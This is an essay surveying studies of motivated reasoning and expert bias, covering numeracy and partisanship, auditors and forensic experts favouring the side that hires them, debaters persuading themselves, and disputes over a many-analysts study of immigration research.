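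Her neighbour starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the ban works. The same glance raises his odds to 6 to 1, or 86%, so he sees little need to check. If both are good with numbers, she will find the correct answer and he will not, whereas checking gains her little if both are bad with numbers. Skill therefore widens the gap between them, even if neither wants a particular answer.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring whether the table agreed with what each participant already believed. Agreement with prior beliefs raised accuracy by about 6 points, but accounting for it reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Neither effect grew with numeracy. Most of the partisan gap therefore remained, which is some evidence of real motivated reasoning. However, a few survey answers measure beliefs imprecisely, so a participant's party may still reflect expectations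 that those answers missed.

Yu and Opfer (2024) got a different result in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*. They asked 1,000 Americans to mark, on a scale from −100 to 100, whether gun control was likely to decrease or increase crime, or whether a new skin cream was likely to decrease or increase rashes. Participants then read a version of the original problem. Numeracy widened the gap between people whose prior attitude the data confirmed and people whose prior attitude the data contradicted, but not the gap between political groups. The same thing happened with the skin cream, where no one had a political identity to protect.

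The data have odd features that weaken this apparently strong support for the prior-belief explanation. Participants were right 37% of the time when the skin-cream data agreed with their attitude and 61% when the data contradicted it, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied on prior beliefs. In half of the conditions, numerate participants were less accurate than others, even about the cream. The analysis of prior attitudes was also unplanned. The study shows that party is a poor stand-in for belief, since political outlook correlated only weakly (0.24) with opinions about gun control, but it does not establish that prior beliefs explain the original finding.

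An engineer who sincerely expects good scores may check results as selectively as one who hopes for them, so the innocent explanation is little reassurance to readers of an expert's report.

### Having a skill and using it

People can have a skill and still not apply it. Drummond and Fischhoff, who had analysed the survey data on education and polarization, studied this in experiments published in 2019. Participants read a news-style article about a study that supported or opposed their view of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. Some took a test of scientific reasoning before judging the study, and others took it afterwards. Taking the test first reduced bias only when the researchers also told people to apply those reasoning skills to the article.

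Ballarini and Sloman found something similar when they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Numerate participants were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. The study had 55 participants, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that skill helps people judge an explanation they are shown, even if they would not have looked for it themselves.

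Making the answer easier to see can also help. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for extremism, then showed them the same table again with some help. Instructions for calculating the percentages reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer found that drawing the data on number lines raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, though the improvement was no larger for political topics than for skin cream.

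These results suggest that some of the bias comes from difficulty, since people who cannot easily read the evidence fall back on what they believe. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because numerate people find the table easier and yet were about as biased as everyone else in most of the replications. Baker and colleagues also found a partisan gap on their easiest problems.

### Judges outside and inside the courtroom

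Kahan has himself published evidence that expertise can protect people from bias. He and his colleagues asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to interpret statutes. *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, a post on the blog of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes the experiment and what he thinks it implies about scientists.

The researchers kept each legal question the same but changed who would benefit from the answer. In one problem, the people whose conduct was at issue were either illegal immigrants or workers building a border fence. In another, a family counselling clinic was either for or against abortion rights. The statutes were ambiguous, so participants could favour the side they liked.

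Members of the public and law students favoured the answer that fitted their values, but judges and lawyers gave similar answers to one another whatever their values. Kahan attributes this to professional judgement, the habits of mind that people acquire through training and practice in a field. Part of this judgement is recognising what kind of problem one is looking at before any deliberate reasoning.

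The law students were presumably capable, and many would soon be lawyers, but they were biased in the same way as the public. This suggests that professional experience protects against the bias more than general ability does. If so, numeracy scores may be a poor guide to how an experienced statistician or engineer behaves at work.

The protection was also narrow. Judges and lawyers who were impartial about statutes still divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else when the researchers asked about risks such as climate change or legal marijuana. An AI researcher might similarly be fair when judging a statistical method but not when judging whether a product is good for society.

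Because the statutes were ambiguous, the experiment measured whether the judges agreed, not whether they were right. Kahan sees the same problem with scientists, who might agree because their training leads them to weigh evidence well or because their field has made certain beliefs a condition of belonging. In the second case, outsiders would see an impressive consensus and could not easily tell that it was biased. Kahan considers the evidence on scientists equivocal and calls both explanations plausible conjectures.

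The judges also had no stake in the imaginary case beyond their sympathies, since its outcome would not have affected their salary, employer or reputation. The study therefore supports the view that professional training can counter political bias, but it is weaker evidence about conflicts of interest.

### From reading data to reporting them

The replications have mostly settled one part of the dispute by showing that analytical skill does not reliably amplify or remove political bias in the public. Numerate people usually read data more accurately. The best estimate comes from the 2023 study, in which numerate people made fewer mistakes but favoured their own side as much as others did.

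Experts can read evidence correctly and still report it incorrectly. Chung and colleagues distinguish between failing to absorb an unwelcome fact and absorbing it but giving a more convenient answer. They promised payment before showing the table so that they could study the failure to absorb. An expert who writes for an employer may analyze a test correctly and understand that it went badly, then leave it out or describe it in gentle terms. Greater skill would help her understand the test, but it would not give her a reason to publish the result.

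## The view that pay and role matter more than skill

A third view is that an expert's conclusions depend mainly on who she works for. Competent, honest people drift towards their employer's side, usually without noticing, and skill does little to prevent this.

Auditors are the standard example. American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside accountants check their financial reports, and investors rely on those accountants to be independent. But the company chooses and pays its auditor. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) was written after a series of scandals in which auditors had approved badly wrong accounts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, had audited both Enron, which later cut its reported profits by $650 million, and WorldCom, which cut its own by $9 billion.

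### Moral seduction

Regulators mostly looked for corrupt accountants who had knowingly approved false figures. Moore and colleagues accept that this happens but think it is the exception. They argue that the pressures to slant a conclusion usually build up gradually, and that most professionals do not notice how far their judgment has shifted. They call this process moral seduction.

They illustrate it with an imaginary auditor. In the first year, she accepts an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and she overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year the accounts clearly break the rules. She approves them to avoid admitting two years of errors, and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they did. She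 would probably have refused if the client had asked for all of this at the start.

Several features of the job push auditors to favor their clients. Clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and many auditors hope to work for a client one day. By 1999, the major accounting firms made 70% of their profits from consulting and other non-audit services. Auditors also only have to approve or reject figures the client has prepared, and people are more willing to endorse someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An annoyed client is also a more immediate problem than a possible lawsuit over a bad audit.

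The evidence from real audits is weaker than the theory. Studies have found mixed results on whether consulting fees bias auditors, and Moore and colleagues concede that they have only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The critic Nelson replied that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was the greater risk. This is an argument about policy and doesn't supply the missing data.

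The right remedy depends on whether auditors are corrupt or have drifted into believing what suits their clients. A corrupt auditor knows what she is doing, so heavier penalties might deter her. They would not deter an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts are acceptable, and investigators will find no incriminating email. Paying auditors to give an accurate answer in private should help distinguish the two, because those who are only pretending to agree with their client should then stop.

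### Private estimates

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this prediction with 112 people recruited from newspaper advertisements and two Pittsburgh campuses. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone read the same file about a company called E-Settle. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel chose $14 million.

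The agents stayed biased in private. Those working for sellers put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and those working for buyers put it at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. The agents could bet on their own accuracy, and those with accurate estimates were no more likely to do so than the others.

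The experiment also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some depended on the client for later business. The method of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it. In a follow-up experiment in which everyone received a fixed fee, getting to know the client beforehand made no significant difference either.

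These results suggest that having a side is enough to bias people, but they are weak evidence that pay has no effect. Only 56 participants were agents, and the researchers divided them into six groups by role and pay, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The stakes were also only a few dollars, much less than a salary or a large shareholding.

Experiments with mock litigants show that this kind of bias enters when people read a case already knowing which side they are on. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews these experiments. In 1993, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues had 160 people argue one side of a fictitious trial and predict what the judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than defendants. In 1995, the same researchers told some participants their side before they read the case and told others only afterwards.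 The gap between opponents' predictions was about $25,500 larger among those told beforehand, even though the researchers paid for accuracy.

The likely reason is that people who know their side interpret each fact in its favor as they read, and can't easily reread the case neutrally afterward. Someone who learns her side later already has a more balanced impression. An employee who tests her company's product is in the worse position, because she knows her side before she sees any data. The size of the effect is less certain, since when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in 2019, the effects were on average about half as large, though still substantial.

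### Professionals with an assigned client

Most of these participants were not experts, and a professional might have learned to set a client's interests aside. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also ran an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in America, who had an average of five years' experience. Each auditor judged five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor who might buy into the company.

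Auditors approved the company's accounting 29% of the time when they worked for it and 21% of the time when they worked for the investor. Years of experience made no detectable difference. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the paper reports this result as not significant and gives test statistics for it that do not match, so it deserves little weight.

An 8-point difference is modest, but the pressure was modest too, because the client was imaginary and nobody had to justify a decision to it. The auditors were also unusually wary, since they had all recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Most were young, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about auditors with decades of practice. It also can't show which group was closer to the truth, because the problems had no clear answer.

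Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, showed a larger bias. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of them to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on the PCL-R, which measures psychopathic traits on a scale from 0 to 40, and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will offend again.

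Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts in the three main cases gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. Accidental disagreement, which is common among experts, would have made the defence's score higher just as often.

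The researchers later sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard reports that the experts still did not see the bias in themselves. Each had scored the offenders for only one side and had no scores of their own for the other side to compare, so the bias was visible only in the averages.

### More judgement, more bias

The gap between the two sides was smaller on the Static-99R than on the PCL-R. According to a Palo Alto University summary for practitioners, the Static-99R is more structured than the PCL-R and relies less on clinical inference and subjective judgement. The same experts had read the same files for the same supposed employer, so the difference must come from the instruments. The most plausible reason is that the PCL-R leaves more room for judgement, though two instruments are a small sample and they differ in other ways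 too.

Evaluators who use a structured score still choose how to report it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 evaluators who assess sex offenders. The way they presented scores varied with the side they usually worked for. An evaluator can make the same score look more alarming by comparing the offender with a high-risk group or by quoting reoffending rates over ten years. AI developers have a similar choice when they decide which baseline to report beside a benchmark score. The evaluators weren't randomly assigned to a side, so the survey can't show that the employer caused the difference.

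A recent experiment with random assignment also found more bias in the evidence participants selected than in their ratings. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to rate the credibility of a child's allegation of sexual abuse from 0 to 100. Each participant believed that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had engaged them. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. But when participants listed the evidence that mattered most to them, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

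The second result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and the first narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so the contrast may be partly luck. Two earlier teams had tried to create this bias in credibility assessments using the same case materials and letters from lawyers, and only one succeeded. The effect of having a client therefore does not appear in every experiment. When it does, a reader who checks only an expert's final rating may miss it.

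People can also favour their own work when nobody employs them to do so. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compares studies of three risk instruments, including the Static-99. The instruments' scores had a correlation of 0.37 with later offending in studies by their own authors, and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. They therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in reoffending in the authors' studies and 8% in the others. The authors may have used their instruments more carefully, but a court that relied only on their studies would still expect better predictions than other people got.

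### Skilled persuaders who persuade themselves

Competitive debaters are a useful test of whether skill protects people from motivated reasoning, because they are practised at arguing whichever side they draw. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers openly assigned sides at random, so debaters had no reason to take their side as a hint about who was right. They then had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing any research.

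Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual claims were to be true. Each claim would help one side's case. They also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

Before the organisers announced the motion, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side believed more in the facts that suited it, and their beliefs were 7 percentage points apart. They were also 6 points apart in how strong they thought the case was. An hour of debate did not bring them together. The gap was then 5 points on the facts and 8 on the strength of the case. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in the laboratory studies the researchers reviewed,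 which suggests that such effects are smaller outside the laboratory.

One cause was a one-sided search for arguments, in which debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The debaters knew they had been preparing one side of the case but did not correct for it when judging the motion.

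The next table shows how the gaps between the two sides just before the debate varied with experience and past success. The figures are in percentage points and come from the researchers' statistical model.

| Debaters | Gap in factual beliefs | Gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| More experienced | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Less successful | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| More successful | 4.2 | 6.8 |

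The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as wide for experienced and successful debaters as for other debaters, and the gap in confidence was about the same. This is evidence against the view that skill makes people more biased. If better arguers were also better at convincing themselves, both gaps should have been wider for them.

It also shows that the third view can be overstated. On questions of fact, experience was associated with a difference of about 6 points, nearly as large as the average effect of being on a side. Experience seems to have helped much less with judging the overall strength of the case, which is closer to what an expert does when deciding whether a product is safe or a set of accounts is fair. The comparison is limited because nobody assigned the debaters their experience, and years of debating don't measure analytical skill. None of the experiments in this section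 measured numeracy, so they can't establish that role matters more than skill in general.

Knowing about the bias did not remove it either. The tournaments' adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly. There was also weak evidence that debaters did slightly better when they already believed the facts that suited their side. If that is right, an organisation that wants to persuade outsiders has some reason to prefer employees who believe in its case.

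### Telling people what they want to hear

A report also depends on what its readers want. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) studied this with American social media users. A sender learned the true answer to a factual question, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than citizens. The sender then chose whether to send a true or false message to a receiver, who rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more when the receiver rated them as truthful, while the others' pay did not depend on the rating.

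Paying people to seem truthful made them lie more. The share of false messages rose by 7.3 percentage points, from roughly 21% to 29%. Senders who were paid for their ratings were also 7.1 points more likely to lie when the false answer suited the receiver's political party than when the true answer did. Senders without this incentive did not adjust their messages to the receiver's party. A second experiment found the same pattern with larger differences.

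The senders expected receivers to find welcome news more believable, and Thaler shows that they were right but overestimated the effect. The receivers did not adjust for this and rated both groups of senders as equally truthful, although one group lied more. On political questions, most senders were also willing to pay to learn a receiver's party, and they used the information to send more false messages.

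These senders knew the truth and misreported it, so the experiment is about deliberate dishonesty rather than self-deception. It suggests that pay can change what people say without changing what they believe. The E-Settle experiment also suggests this, since the agents' pay had some effect on the advice they gave openly but no significant effect on their private estimates.

An expert's reputation is therefore a poor safeguard when the people who judge her want a particular answer and can't check it. An internal evaluator whose managers hope for good news could earn a reputation for reliability by giving it to them. Thaler's result applies less well where the truth comes out later, because his receivers rated each message without finding out whether it was true.

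### Do clients simply hire experts who agree with them?

The main objection to the third view is that employers might not change anyone's mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out that lawyers deliberately look for experts who are likely to support their side. Companies may also attract scientists who already believe in their products. Experts would then agree with their employers because people who already held those views got the jobs, and each would have said the same thing whoever was paying.

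In American hearings on whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences, experts for the state gave much higher PCL-R scores than experts for the defence. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) followed up this finding in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*. The gap could arise because lawyers select experts who already lean their way or because experts drift towards the side that hires them, and data from real cases can't show which. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes the general point that field studies show experts to be partial but can't explain why.

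Random assignment rules out selection as an explanation within an experiment. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned their experts to the two sides, so harsh and lenient scorers should have been about equally common on each. The three-point gap must therefore have come from something that happened after the assignment.

Selection can still matter in court, where its effect can add to that of working for a side. Suppose, as a made-up example, that experts' scores for an offender follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 points before anyone hires them. If the prosecution hires only from the higher-scoring half and the defence only from the lower-scoring half, their experts will differ by about 4.8 points on average. If working for a side then adds 3 points, the gap in court will be 7.8. A researcher with only the court records could not tell how much of that gap came from each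 cause, and a randomised experiment would measure only the 3 points from working for a side.

Random assignment also can't show why having a client changed people's judgement. In the study of credibility assessments, the letter from each side's lawyer stressed that side's evidence, so participants may have been reasonably persuaded by what they read. The forensic experts might have knowingly given their supposed employer what it wanted. That explanation is less likely in the E-Settle and debating experiments, because participants answered privately and were paid for accuracy, but the E-Settle agents were not professionals and most of the debaters were students.

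These experiments also lasted minutes or hours, but moral seduction is supposed to take years. No experiment described here kept experts with one employer long enough to test whether small concessions grow into large ones. Long employment could strengthen the bias as loyalty and past decisions accumulate, or weaken it as experts see their mistakes exposed.

Over time, selection and drift would probably reinforce each other. Auditors who drift towards a client's view are more likely to keep the contract, so those who remain will tend to be those who drifted. Hiring auditors with no prior opinion would not prevent this, because the client would still decide whom to keep. A reform of environmental audits in Gujarat, India, took that decision away from the audited companies.

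## Do scientists' wishes change how they judge and analyse evidence?

University scientists can want a particular result because it would support a theory they have defended or a policy they favour, even though many have no client and earn the same salary whatever they find. Researchers have tested whether such wishes affect how scientists judge and analyse evidence by asking scientists to rate studies with welcome or unwelcome conclusions, and by giving many teams the same data and comparing their answers.

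### Rating a study by its conclusion

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reports a laboratory experiment with advanced science graduate students, followed by a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Both groups rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. Among the students, the difference was larger for those with strong beliefs. Participants had years of scientific training and were judging research quality, a task much closer to an expert's work than interpreting a single table about skin cream.

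In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. People whose predictions were correct rated the study's method more highly than people whose predictions were wrong. They also found the result more important and more interesting, even though it seemed more obvious to them.

The scientists in Koehler's study may only have been defending what they expected to be true. Experiments on politically sensitive research come closer to testing the effect of wishes, and *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two. In 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts were identical except that half concluded that the activists had higher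 well-being than other students and half concluded that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it concluded that the activists had higher well-being.

In a similar experiment in 2022, Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to assess a fictitious study of relations between majority and minority groups. The reviewers rated the research design as better when the conclusion had left-liberal implications, although the design was the same in both versions. This result is an average over all the reviewers, so it does not show that those on the left were responsible for the difference.

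Reviewers can also be influenced by who made a claim. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, showed statements to 2,425 economists in 19 countries and randomly varied the source they gave for each one. They found that both ideology and the authority of the source biased the economists' views. Some deference to a respected source is sensible, particularly for an economist who knows little about the topic.

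### When it is reasonable to distrust a surprise

A scientist who trusts a study less because its result surprises her isn't necessarily biased. Suppose that 70% of studies in a field are sound and 30% have a flaw that readers can't detect from the report. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time, while a flawed one is right only half the time. The scientist is 90% sure that a drug works before she reads a study reporting that it does.

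She should expect a sound study to favour the drug with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and a flawed one to favour it with a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that this study is sound:

0.7 × 0.82 / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 79%

If the study had found that the drug did not work, the 0.82 would become 0.18 and the answer would be 46%. The next table repeats the calculation for scientists who were less sure about the drug.

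| Prior belief that the drug works | Chance the study is sound if it favours the drug | Chance the study is sound if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 73% | 66% |
| 90% | 79% | 46% |

An impartial scientist should rate the same method lower when it produces an answer she thought unlikely, and the more confident she was in that view, the lower her rating should be. Koehler's students rated methods this way, so their ratings are poor evidence of motivated reasoning.

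This defence fails if the scientist uses her prior belief more than once. If she gives the unfavourable study its proper weight, her confidence in the drug should fall from 90% to 72%. But if she first lowers the study's chance of being sound to 46% because of its result, and then uses that 46% to decide how much the result should count, she counts her prior belief twice and her confidence falls only to 81%. She could easily make this mistake without wanting the drug to work.

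The defence also applies only to faults that readers can't see. Readers who disliked the caffeine study in Kunda's experiment rated its sample size lower, but a surprising result is no reason to do that, because readers can see the sample size for themselves.

Even reasonable distrust can harm a field if reviewers act on it. An editor who rejects every paper that reviewers think is probably unsound would publish the study that favours the drug and reject the one that doesn't. Later readers would then take the published study as independent evidence for the drug, even though the reviewers' existing belief in the drug had helped to get it published.

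The experiments using manuscripts about activists and minorities do not separate wishes from expectations either. A left-leaning psychologist in 1975 may have wanted the activists to be happy, or may have believed that they were. The experiments do show that a manuscript's conclusion affects trained reviewers who are supposed to judge its method.

### Many teams with the same data

People who analyse data can change a study's result, whereas reviewers respond to a finished study. In a many-analysts study, several teams receive the same data and question, and each team decides how to answer it. Their answers can therefore differ only because of their analytic choices, their errors and how they understand the question.

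In a 2018 study, Silberzahn, Uhlmann, Nosek and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answers differed widely, and many people concluded that social science is not rigorous enough to settle such questions. Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the project in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021) and found that most of the variation arose because the question was unclear and the teams interpreted it differently.

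A spread of answers therefore doesn't show bias on its own. To test for bias, organisers can ask researchers about their views before the analysis starts, then check whether their answers line up with those views. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke collected data for such a test in an experiment they began in 2018 and published in 2022. The experiment's question was whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care, pensions and unemployment benefits.

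Each team first had to reproduce an earlier study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no effect in European data from 1996 and 2006. The teams then received survey data from 1985 to 2016 and extended the analysis however they thought best. Before starting, the researchers had said on a scale from 0 to 6 whether their country should make its immigration laws tougher (0) or more relaxed (6).

The data cover 158 researchers in 71 teams, who submitted 1,253 statistical models. Each model estimates how much support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Most estimates were close to zero, but the 10th percentile was a fall of 7.1 points and the 90th a rise of 5.2.

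Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele pointed out that the experiment's effects were consistently small, even though the teams disagreed about statistical significance. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the experiment's principal investigators conceded that they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects.

### Did the teams find what they wanted?

Borjas and Breznau reanalysed these data to see whether the researchers' politics had affected their estimates. They called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members had answered 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2 (nobody had answered 0). They classed the other teams as moderate. The table gives the results before any statistical adjustment.

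| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Models | 575 | 544 | 134 |
| Mean estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Strongly negative and significant | 2.8% | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Strongly positive and significant | 5.9% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

A mean of 0.014 is a rise in support of 1.4 percentage points. The averages are in the order one would expect if the teams' politics mattered, but they are close together. The strongly negative estimates look more striking, although the 11.9% represents only 16 models from a group of nine teams.

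Borjas and Breznau then fitted a regression:

estimate = α × team's view of immigration + controls + error

The coefficient α measures how much the estimate changes with the team's view. The models were weighted so that a team with 36 of them counted no more than a team with three. After controlling for the researchers' disciplines, statistical skill and experience with the topic, and for team size, the gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. This is large, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates, but imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.15.

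The experiment has a clear advantage over Koehler's because its organisers asked researchers separately what they wanted and what they expected. More than half expected immigration to reduce support somewhat, but their expectations were almost uncorrelated (−0.08) with their views on immigration law. Teams that expected a fall in support also did not find significantly lower estimates than other teams. Expectations are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, if it is real.

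The question about immigration law may not have measured which result the researchers wanted to find. A commenter on a blog post about the dispute notes that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. A researcher with this view would count as pro-immigration but would want to find that immigration reduces that support.

### Five analytic choices

Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to five decisions. Teams chose whether to combine the answers about different programmes into one score, and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly net migration. They also chose whether to use a multilevel model that allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every available country, and whether to add the 2016 survey.

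No single decision mattered much, but some combinations of decisions did. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each of the 58 combinations the teams used. On average, the combinations that pro-immigration teams chose had estimates 0.058 higher than those that anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54%.

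Both shares are probably too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. When only one team used a combination, the combination's average is that team's result. If each of the 71 teams had used a different combination, this method would have attributed the whole gap to the five decisions, whatever its real cause.

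Borjas and Breznau also can't say how the teams arrived at their choices, because nobody recorded the models the teams tried and dropped. One fairly innocent explanation they offer is that analysis takes time, and a researcher who has found an appealing result may see little reason to keep looking. Kahan's numerate partisans do the same when they stop at a first answer they like.

A habit like this affects how much weight a published result deserves. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) asks whether a result should carry the same weight when it supports a theory the researcher believes as when it refutes it. The two results should not carry the same weight if the researcher can choose between analyses. Suppose each analysis gives the right answer 80% of the time, and she tries up to three, stopping as soon as one supports her theory.

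If the three analyses err independently, she will report support 99% of the time when the theory is true and 49% of the time when it is false. Her favourable report has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, compared with 4 for a single analysis chosen in advance. An unfavourable report means all three analyses went against the theory, and has a likelihood ratio of 64 against it. Analyses of the same data usually share their errors, so the real difference would be smaller, but readers should still give more weight to results that an author did not want.

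Borjas and Breznau warn that artificial intelligence could make it much easier to search for a model that confirms what a researcher already thinks. They add that a future system might also learn to detect ideological bias.

### Why the 2022 analysis found no effect

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke had used the same data and concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain why their results differed. Breznau, who co-wrote both papers, at first doubted the correlation that he and Borjas later reported, according to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*.

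Borjas and Breznau trace the contradiction to the earlier regression, which included the teams' views alongside many features of their models. If views affect estimates through the choice of model, comparing teams that chose the same model will hide the effect.

A simple case with two methods shows why. Method A always estimates +5 and method B always estimates −5. Pro-immigration teams choose A 80% of the time, and anti-immigration teams choose it 20% of the time. Pro-immigration teams will then average +3 and anti-immigration teams −3, a gap of 6. But there is no gap among teams that used the same method, so a regression that controls for method would show no effect of politics.

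Borjas and Breznau are right that someone who wants to know whether scientists' wishes affect results should not control for the decisions through which those wishes would act. But this means only that the 2022 analysis could have missed an effect, not that there was one.

### Discipline controls and four missing teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the effect was an artefact of three questionable decisions about how to code the researchers' disciplines, construct the outcome and weight the models. They note that the 2026 paper they reanalysed uses a different outcome and weighting from the 2022 paper, and that the effect is indistinguishable from zero with the 2022 versions. The two papers therefore disagree partly because of these changes, and not only because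 of the problem with the 2022 regression.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the Substack newsletter Stats and Society, gives a more detailed account of their comment. One objection is that the effect appears only after adjusting for discipline. Borjas and Breznau (2026) report the figures themselves in *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Without controls, the gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.03. Using each team's average answer on the immigration scale instead gives an effect of 0.00. Controlling for discipline alone raises the gap to 0.10.

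Statisticians call this suppression, and it can be genuine. Suppose two disciplines are the same size. In the first, 80% of researchers favour immigration and the usual methods give low estimates. In the second, only 20% favour it and the usual methods give estimates 5 points higher. Within each discipline, researchers who favour immigration get estimates 3 points higher than their colleagues do. Across both disciplines, the two political groups have the same average estimate, because the difference in methods exactly cancels the effect of politics. Controlling for discipline would correctly reveal that effect.

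Borjas and Breznau control for discipline because a discipline's training may shape both a researcher's politics and her methods. Auspurg and Brüderl object that the paper never explains why differences between disciplines would mask the effect of politics in this case. They warn that such suppression, without a theoretical reason for it, is often a sign that the model is wrong.

Their other main objection is that Borjas and Breznau's adjustment for disciplines removed four teams from the comparison, with 80 estimates between them, whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Borjas and Breznau adjusted separately for different mixes of disciplines. When only one team has a particular mix, the adjustment fits that team's average exactly, leaving nothing that the team's politics could explain. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically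 significant.

Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models, and in 81 of them they could not distinguish the effect from zero. The three exceptions were the preferred model in the 2026 paper and two close variants, which Borjas and Breznau had presented as robustness checks.

### How well the reply answers the critics

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism, call the claim of a coding error false, and see no need to correct their conclusions.

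They have a point about the word "error". Their paper describes the coding openly, and their supplement also reports a simpler version that uses only the lead author's discipline. That version should leave fewer teams in a category of their own, and it still gives a gap of 0.068 (standard error 0.028). But the objection doesn't depend on the word, because a conclusion about scientists in general is fragile if counting four of the 71 teams changes it.

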